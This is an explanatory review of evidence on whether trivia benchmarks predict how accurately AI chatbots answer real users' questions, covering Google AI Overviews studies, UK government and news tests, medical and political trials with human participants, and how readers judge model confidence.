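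People also ask follow-up questions. For one part of its evaluation, the Government Digital Service scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. If the pairs came from those conversations, people asked between two and three questions per conversation on average. Trivia tests normally put each question in a new conversation, so they don't measure whether a model remembers what the user has already said or drops a right answer when the user objects.

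### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini models write from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. They are a useful case because researchers have tested them with both trivia and real searches.

The AI company Oumi ran the trivia test at the request of The New York Times. It entered SimpleQA's questions into Google Search, saved each AI overview and the passages it cited, and had GPT-5 compare the answer with the key. Oumi did this in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

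Oumi also used its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim in an overview. Among the correct overviews, the share that the sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported was therefore roughly

October: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.54

February: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.40

Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. So accuracy rose by 6 points, while the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages fell by about 14 points. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a user can't confirm it by following the link.

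The accuracy figure also covers only the fact that the question asked for, so it leaves out other errors that someone reading the whole answer would absorb. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death.

Google got some answers wrong by misreading a good source. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the organisation's website, which lists him as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Haas and colleagues had reported that models with search do nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so 91% was slightly disappointing. The Decoder suggests that Google was probably using a less capable version of Gemini 3 in search at the time. If so, the best Gemini model's benchmark scores were a poor guide to what people saw when they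 searched.

Google called the study flawed. Its spokesperson said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for.

The first complaint is true but can't explain much of the result. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems. Even if Google had been marked wrong on all of those, they would account for about a third of its errors in February. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, which has corrected answers, but Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about 3 points.

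The second complaint, that SimpleQA's questions are unlike real searches, is much stronger. They are more obscure than most searches but also unusually easy to look up, so the accuracy of Google's overviews on ordinary questions could be higher or lower than 91%. Switching to SimpleQA Verified would fix the answer key, but its questions are a subset of SimpleQA's and no more like real searches.

Search Engine Land made a similar mistake in the other direction when it multiplied the SimpleQA error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The total would be about 51 million if every search produced an overview, but Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of their searches, which would reduce it to about 7 million. Both figures assume that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, which nobody has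 shown.

(A fair verdict on AI Overviews would also need a comparison with what people would otherwise have read. The Decoder notes that Oumi didn't check whether users would have got better answers from the ordinary search results.)

### Two measures of unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues studied overviews for the trending searches described above. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the cited pages. They found that 11.0% were unsupported, while Oumi's figure for trivia was 33%. The studies differ in too many ways for these figures to show that the overviews are three times as reliable on real searches as on trivia.

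| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | SimpleQA questions | Trending US searches |
| Text used to check claims | Cited passages | Full text of the cited pages |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | At least 39% | 41.9% |
| Checked whether answers were correct | Yes, for the fact asked for | No |

The two studies checked claims against different text, which may explain much of the gap. If an overview cites one paragraph of a long article but takes a second fact from further down the page, Oumi would count that fact as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Oumi also kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could find.

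The 11.0% is also easy to confuse with Oumi's 39%, which counts whole overviews instead of claims. Overviews in the trending study contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews. If the unsupported claims had been scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have had none (0.89^13). In fact, 41.9% had none, so the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. The 41.9% is close to Oumi's 39%, but that may well be a coincidence because the methods differ so much.

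Of the 98,020 claims, 7.0% didn't appear in the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had sources that disagreed with each other. In one contradiction, an overview said NASA's crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source said the spacecraft would only loop around it. The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers couldn't read social media and video pages, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one of these. If those pages supported all the claims in question, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a correct forecast could appear unsupported.

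The two studies tested the same product within about two months of each other, but we still can't tell from their figures how often it answers an ordinary question correctly. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether claims were true, so a claim copied faithfully from a mistaken web page counts as supported. Oumi did check whether answers were correct, but only for trivia questions.

### Questions about government services

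In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tried to test models on realistic questions with known answers. They took text from 2,781 pages of the UK government's website and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from it. The model wrote each question for an imaginary person with a given age, education and income, in the style of posts on forums such as Reddit. The resulting dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions, most of them about how to do something. The expected answers average about 500 characters.

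Eleven models answered without search. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply into separate claims and checked whether the expected answer supported them. The benchmark uses the same formula as Luo and colleagues' score for long answers, which is the harmonic mean of two quantities. The first is the share of claims that are supported. The second is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, capped at 1.

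These are some of the results:

| Model | Average score | Median score | Standard deviation | Abstained | Extra claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.233 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

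ChatGPT 5.2 had a better median than Claude Haiku 4.5 but a lower average and a much wider spread. Its figures are roughly what we would see if 85% of its answers scored 0.96 and the other 15% scored zero. A person who asked it a typical question would get an excellent answer, but about one person in seven might get one that had little in common with the official guidance. The model abstained on only 0.2% of questions, so almost none of those people would get an "I don't know". (The comparison with Claude is rough, because the OpenAI models reached through ChatGPT's developer service answered 500 questions and most of the others answered 7,355.)

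The scores are less trustworthy than this pattern. Claude's replies contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers, and a score of 0.873 requires at least 77% of a reply's claims to be supported. If an expected answer has 12 facts, a typical Claude reply would contain about 29 claims, and those 12 facts would have to support about 22 of them. Some of those claims may be parts of a single fact, but the judge was probably also too generous. The judge was also one of the models tested, which may have helped it finish so close to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

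The questions are also less realistic than they look, because the program that generated them already had the answers, as a quiz writer does. They therefore probably include few of the muddled or unanswerable questions that the developers of GOV.UK Chat had to deal with.

GOV.UK Chat was tested on questions people actually asked. Its developers report that experts and automated tools rated 90% of its answers as accurate, up from 76% in the earliest test, and that it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to questions it answered, about 79% of the questions within its scope got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Many of the "inaccurate" answers weren't false but addressed only part of the question.

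The Government Digital Service was evaluating its own chatbot, which draws only on official guidance, so other chatbots may do worse on the same questions. Still, the chatbot's approach to doubtful questions is more helpful than simply answering or declining, because a clarifying question can often avoid both bad advice and no advice. The Open Data Institute, where Majithia works, argues that no advice is better than bad advice on matters like benefits and tax.

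### Questions about the news

The largest test of news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They looked at accuracy, sources, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) reports that each broadcaster asked 30 questions and that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

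That 45% includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors, so it isn't an error rate like a SimpleQA score. About a third of the answers had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated information. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. But 72% of Gemini's answers had faulty or missing attributions, compared with 15% of Copilot's. So Gemini's poor result came largely from sourcing problems, which trivia tests don't measure.

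The EBU tested apps, and an app may use a different model from the one that tops a leaderboard. Its results therefore don't prove that trivia scores are misleading, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best models at closed-book trivia in 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2% on closed-book questions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7%. The EBU results also describe assistants from mid-2025, whose makers have since replaced the models behind them.

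More recent tests had mixed results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The study's headline figure of 90% also counts bias and poor choice of sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot that does well against known propaganda can still get an election date or a candidate's record wrong.

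Full Fact tested whether a chatbot's answers stay reliable from one day to the next, which the larger studies couldn't do. In 2026, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current they were, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

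Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. A few were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. With only 22 questions, the study is weak evidence of how often this happens across all subjects, but much better evidence that a chatbot's answer can be worse from one day to another, which a benchmark run once would miss.

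In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several models harder questions, about false claims circulating online, just before publishing articles on those claims. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled pictures and videos. Only some answers improved once the articles were online. Grok first said, wrongly, that the New York mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass". After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok corrected this but then claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

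The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and Full Fact chose claims that were likely to cause trouble. It also used the companies' developer services instead of the ordinary apps. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI raised a similar objection about ChatGPT. These are good reasons not to rank the apps by this trial, but the same objections apply to most trivia scores, since laboratories also usually test models outside the apps people use.

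### Testing the same models on both

None of these studies measured how accurately the same models answered both trivia and real users' questions. This is a serious gap, because using trivia scores to choose a chatbot for everyday questions assumes that models with higher scores also answer those questions more accurately.

CitizenQuery-UK provides only weak evidence on this question. Two of its 11 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, also took the closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, where o3 scored 57.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 51.5%. On the government questions, o3 also scored slightly higher, 0.810 to 0.787. But when the prompt included three sample answers, GPT-4.1 scored higher, 0.800 to 0.780. Differences this small, on 500 questions each, could easily be due to chance.

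*The FACTS Leaderboard* itself comes closer, because the same 15 models took four tests. Besides the closed-book trivia, there were questions about images, puzzles that require several web searches, and requests to summarise or answer questions from a supplied document. The link between two tests can be measured by a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models finish in the same order on both and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The published scores give these correlations with closed-book accuracy:

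| Other test | Rank correlation with trivia accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions about images | 0.54 |
| Questions requiring search | 0.23 |
| Tasks based on a supplied document | 0.28 |

The highest correlation makes sense, since a model often needs stored knowledge to recognise what an image shows. The other two are weak. For example, o3 scored 57.1% on trivia and GPT-5 mini scored 16.0%, but on the document tasks GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% and o3 scored 36.2%. A company that used trivia accuracy to choose between them for a chatbot that answers from its own documents would have made a bad choice.

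Fifteen models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0.28 is compatible with anything from no link to a fairly strong one. Google may also have lowered the correlation with search by removing some search questions that its own Gemini models could answer. But leaving out the three Gemini models raises that correlation only from 0.23 to about 0.32.

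These tests also aren't samples of what people ask. One search question requires adding the birth years of three boxers, a sum few people have ever needed to know. The weak correlations are evidence that trivia accuracy doesn't predict accuracy on other factual tasks well, and we can only guess whether it better predicts accuracy on everyday questions.

How often a model declines to answer seems to carry over between tests much better. The leaderboard also reports the share of questions each model didn't attempt, and the rank correlation between these shares on the trivia and search tests is about 0.79. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45.1% of the trivia questions and 22.6% of the search questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% and 4.4%. Both tests use short answers, so this doesn't show that a model cautious on trivia will also be cautious about someone's benefits claim. But the abstention rate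 may be the more useful result of a trivia test for predicting a model's behavior elsewhere.

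## What happens when people act on the answers?

A good answer doesn't help much if the person asking left out an important detail or can't tell which part of the reply to believe. Much of the evidence comes from medical advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About half of those 63 had followed the advice, and only about a fifth had checked it against another source. People followed advice from search engines and health websites more often, but also checked it more often.

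### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. The team, led from the University of Oxford, worked with three doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a life-threatening bleed around the brain). Each scenario included irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

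Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined being the patient in one or two of these scenarios. They had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which could search the internet) or no chatbot. The control group, which had no chatbot, could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

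The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time.

People using the same models did much worse. Each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which works out to at most about 48% of responses. The control group and the chatbot groups showed no statistically significant difference in choosing the right action. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

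The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy people lost. A response counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was at least 12 percentage points.

Bean and colleagues conclude on their website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The results on naming conditions support this, but the groups did about equally well at choosing an action, which matters more to most patients.

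### Where the exchange broke down

Useful information got lost at two points. The first was between the user and the model, as these figures for naming a relevant condition show:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst with the full scenario and best in conversation, though the margins of error in the last column overlap.

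To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

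In the most alarming case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the second person describing the headache as sudden. Bean told the newspaper that very small changes in wording made very big differences.

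The second loss came after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final responses included one, so at best about half the people who saw a relevant condition named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their final responses, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

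### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions, which are much cheaper than a trial with people. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model answered over 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

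The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results across scenarios. However, some topics had very few exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), so their scores are noisy, and that noise could easily hide a moderate correlation.

A language model that plays the patient is a cheaper substitute for human testers. The researchers had GPT-4o do this in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and rely on the other model's help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both higher than the rates for people.

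The simulations also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. If a scenario was 10 points easier for the simulated patients, people using the same chatbot were only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the right action, and no better at naming a condition. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong about the action, while real people varied much more. A developer that relied on these simulations would have overestimated how much its chatbot helped and learned little about where it failed.

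### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

All three chatbots in the trial are now old, and OpenAI told The New York Times that its current models are better than the one tested. That is very likely true of the models on their own, but most of the later studies have no human users, so they don't show whether people using the newer models make better decisions.

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers says that tests of triage (judging how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain in newer versions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 written triage cases. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that test on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and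 concluded that how often a model seems to fail depends partly on the format of the test. An exam-style prompt can therefore make a model seem better or worse than it would be at replying to a patient's message.

Models have improved less at gathering the facts they need than one might expect from their exam scores. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gave 32 models a clinical scenario and let them request further information one item at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 68.1% accurate overall. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.69), though this could partly be because stronger models are better at both gathering information and reaching the right answer.

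Doctors ask questions to find out what patients have left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Chatbots can ask questions too, but often don't unless their developers design them to. In an experiment for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people took their own health questions to two AI systems. The ordinary one asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to ask for more context. People found the second version more helpful, but the experiment compared their opinions of the two systems, so it doesn't show whether that version led to better decisions.

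Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians at one hospital supervised all the conversations. None met the criteria, set in advance, for ending a conversation for safety reasons, but in up to six of them a physician stepped in with a correction or an addition. This is encouraging about safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) randomised its participants, but all three groups used AI, each with different instructions, so it can't show whether AI is better than a search engine.

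Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, should be much more informative. It enrolled 6,360 people, who each read one of 48 cases, guessed the cause and the care needed, and then answered again after using either a search engine or DeepSeek's v3 or r1 model. Unlike the Oxford trial, it can show how much each person's answers improved. The registry lists the trial as completed but doesn't give its results. For now, there is good evidence that newer models know more medicine, but very little evidence on whether the gap between the models and their users has narrowed.

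### Can readers tell which answers are right?

One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from the way a model explains it. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read a model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

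The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to the readers. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 means no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
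| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence was fairly useful for identifying doubtful answers, but very little of that information reached readers. Readers' confidence was also much less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

The amount of overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to span the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who are used to a chatbot being right most of the time would overestimate it on such a set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own confidence was a much better guide on the same questions. But most of the readers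 had no expertise in the subjects, and specialists would probably have spotted more mistakes.

### "I am not sure"

In the second experiment, with 179 different people, the researchers began each explanation with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also varied the length. On the trivia questions, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24, while a third kind gave only the answer and the confidence phrase.

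Readers were less confident in answers worded as "somewhat sure" than in those worded as "sure", and least confident in those worded as "not sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

In this experiment, readers saw phrases expressing confidence whether or not they matched the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that did match, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only those cases. Readers' confidence in them was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that a model could communicate its uncertainty in ordinary words. But nobody in the experiment used a system whose phrases consistently matched its confidence, so it doesn't show how people would respond after weeks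 of using one.

Better judgement of the answers also didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices. People who suspected an answer was wrong still needed a better source, but they had only their own knowledge.

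Experts have more knowledge of their own to rely on, and they can benefit a lot from a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 70.8% of cases right unaided and 82.6% with a language model's help. They changed their minds for the better nearly five times as often as for the worse.

But even physicians had trouble recognising bad advice, especially when it came with a supporting citation. The table covers the cases where the physician's unaided answer and the model's advice disagreed and one of them was right.

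| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, resisted the model's incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because wrong advice with a supporting citation may also be more plausible than wrong advice without one. Still, a link helps readers check an answer only if they can recognise when the source is wrong or doesn't settle the case.

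### When chatbots did as well as search

Results on political information are much more favourable to chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, first surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK general election of July 2024. They estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Of those users, 87% thought the chatbots were accurate, although people looking for information often can't judge its accuracy well.

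The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 other people. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They researched two of the topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

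Researching a topic made people believe true statements slightly more and false ones slightly less, by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. The average shifts were under 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users took slightly less time, 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8. In a further study with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a particular view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed how accurate people's beliefs became.

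This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots generally leave people misinformed about politics, but it doesn't show that chatbots and search are equally effective. Research had an effect of 0.26, and the estimated advantage of chatbots over search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends beyond both ends of that range. The data are compatible with chatbots being anywhere from roughly 35% less effective than search to 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they tested only four issues in one country, and that newer chatbots usually search the web while search engines now include AI summaries.

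### Why the results differ

The political and medical trials conflict less than they seem to. In both, people with chatbots did about as well as people without them on the most important outcome, which was the accuracy of their beliefs in the political trial and their choice of care in the medical one. Internet search is also not a very demanding comparison for the medical trial. Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave 5,000 US adults medical cases in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* and found that searching online slightly improved their diagnoses but not their choice of care.

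The medical trial looks worse partly because Bean and colleagues also tested the models alone. Luettgau and colleagues didn't report how the models would have rated the political statements by themselves. If the models would have rated nearly all of them correctly, the small shifts in people's beliefs would also look as if much of the models' accuracy had failed to carry over to users.

This still doesn't explain why people with chatbots failed to name some of the medical conditions. Model quality is an unlikely explanation, because both trials used GPT-4o. Differences in real stakes can't explain much either, since nobody in the medical trial had the condition described and nobody in the political trial had to act on what they learned. Real symptoms might make people describe their problem more carefully, or panic might make them describe it worse, but neither trial tested this.

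A more likely explanation is that people in the medical trial had to work out what to ask. They had to decide which symptoms mattered and often left some out, whereas people in the political trial had already read the statements and knew roughly what to look up. The models did better when given the full scenario, which fits this explanation, but that comparison also removed the human user, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a well-framed question. A direct test would give some users a prepared description of the case, let others write their own, and have all of them make the final decision themselves.

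The kind of task could matter too, because judging a statement someone else has written is easier than coming up with the name of an illness, but this is also untested here. The effects of wording and length on readers' confidence are the best tested of these explanations, since Steyvers and colleagues varied both directly. However, they used quiz questions, and their participants did not have to make decisions such as whether to call an ambulance.

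## What are trivia tests good for?

Trivia tests cost very little to run. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) used 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of *Jeopardy!* to test language models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. By contrast, the Oxford medical trial needed 1,298 participants and seven doctors to test three models.

Marking is easy too, as long as the marker recognises different names for the same thing. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) asked models 19,137 general knowledge questions. Llama-3.1-70B's F-score was 32.3% when it answered freely and 46.0% when it could only choose from a list of standard names. The list may have helped the model by ruling out some wrong answers, so strict marking may not explain the whole gap. Tests such as SimpleQA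 reduce the problem by having a language model mark the answers. People can still dispute a mark, but it is much easier to agree that "Honest Abe" means Lincoln than on whether a chatbot gave good advice about a headache.

Closed-book trivia also isolates what a model has stored. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on anonymised text, so that they learned the language but few facts. The largest got 1.9% of SQuAD's questions right without the paragraphs, compared with 39.7% for the same kind of model trained on ordinary text. When given documents to read, the anonymised models were slightly better calibrated than the ordinary ones. So the closed-book test measured stored facts well, but the confidence of a model that scored near zero could still be useful when it had a source.

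### Bigger models know more facts

Accuracy on trivia also tends to rise with model size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions, from easy to extremely obscure, and used them to test 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time size doubled, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them, but only to within a factor of about three.

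The 91% is probably a bit high, because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions that bigger models do better on. But *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports a similar figure for stored facts, 81%, compared with about 50% for skill with language.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found the same trend with a different task. They asked 16 models for ten real academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Model size and the number of publications on the topic together accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. This is lower than Li's figure partly because each score is based on about ten references, so chance matters more. Within three of the four model families, a model ten times larger scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher on a scale from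 0 to 1.

Newer small models often match much larger old ones on reasoning tests, but Li found no clear improvement over time in how many facts a model of a given size could recall. A developer who picks a small model for its reasoning scores may therefore get one that recalls far fewer facts than a larger model with similar scores, and a trivia test is an easy way to check.

Size is a much poorer guide to whether a model declines to answer when it should. Artificial Analysis found that larger open models were more accurate on AA-Omniscience but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Abstention can also make trivia scores understate what a model knows. Li warns that a cautious model's refusals can hide tens of percentage points of accuracy, much as GPT-5-mini's did on SimpleQA.

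### Why stored facts matter when a model can search

Stored knowledge is still useful when a model can search. A model that recalls a fact can answer sooner and at lower cost, and one that recognises an acronym can write a better search query. Models also answer some questions from memory on tests that are supposed to measure search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models with their search tools turned off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still scored 20.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and gained another 49.4 points with search. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without search but gained only 28.5 points with it. Researchers needed this closed-book run to tell how much of each model's score came from searching.

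Being able to answer a question from memory can also help a model reject a bad source, though models often fail to do so. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 received entirely false passages about questions they had answered correctly from memory. Both abandoned the right answer in about 57% of cases. Training can reduce this failure. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a training method that raised accuracy by about 23% on average over a standard method when the model could answer correctly from memory and the text was wrong.

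A model can't correct a user's false premise from memory unless it knows the relevant fact, but it may know the fact and still fail to correct the premise. A good trivia score is therefore evidence that a model could catch a mistake, but only weak evidence that it will. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models are less likely to correct a false claim when it appears in a routine request, such as one for help with writing. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a small model, Minerva-7B, that corrected falsehoods when asked to but accepted them when the prompt merely assumed them.

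### The case against badly made questions

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argued in 2020 that much of the trouble with question-answering tests comes from badly made question sets. They wanted computer scientists to copy trivia organisers, who have spent decades learning to write questions that have one answer and that the better player is more likely to get right.

One of their examples is a Natural Questions item that asks what year "the us hockey team" won the Olympics. The answer key lists only 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and the question doesn't specify ice hockey. A system gets a point only if its answer rests on the same assumptions as the key, even though other assumptions are reasonable.

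Human experts have this problem too. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) describes a contest in which a team that included professors and trivia champions had to identify who said "i'll make mincemeat out of you". They looked for the person who coined the phrase, but the answer key listed Klondike Kat, a cartoon character known for saying it.

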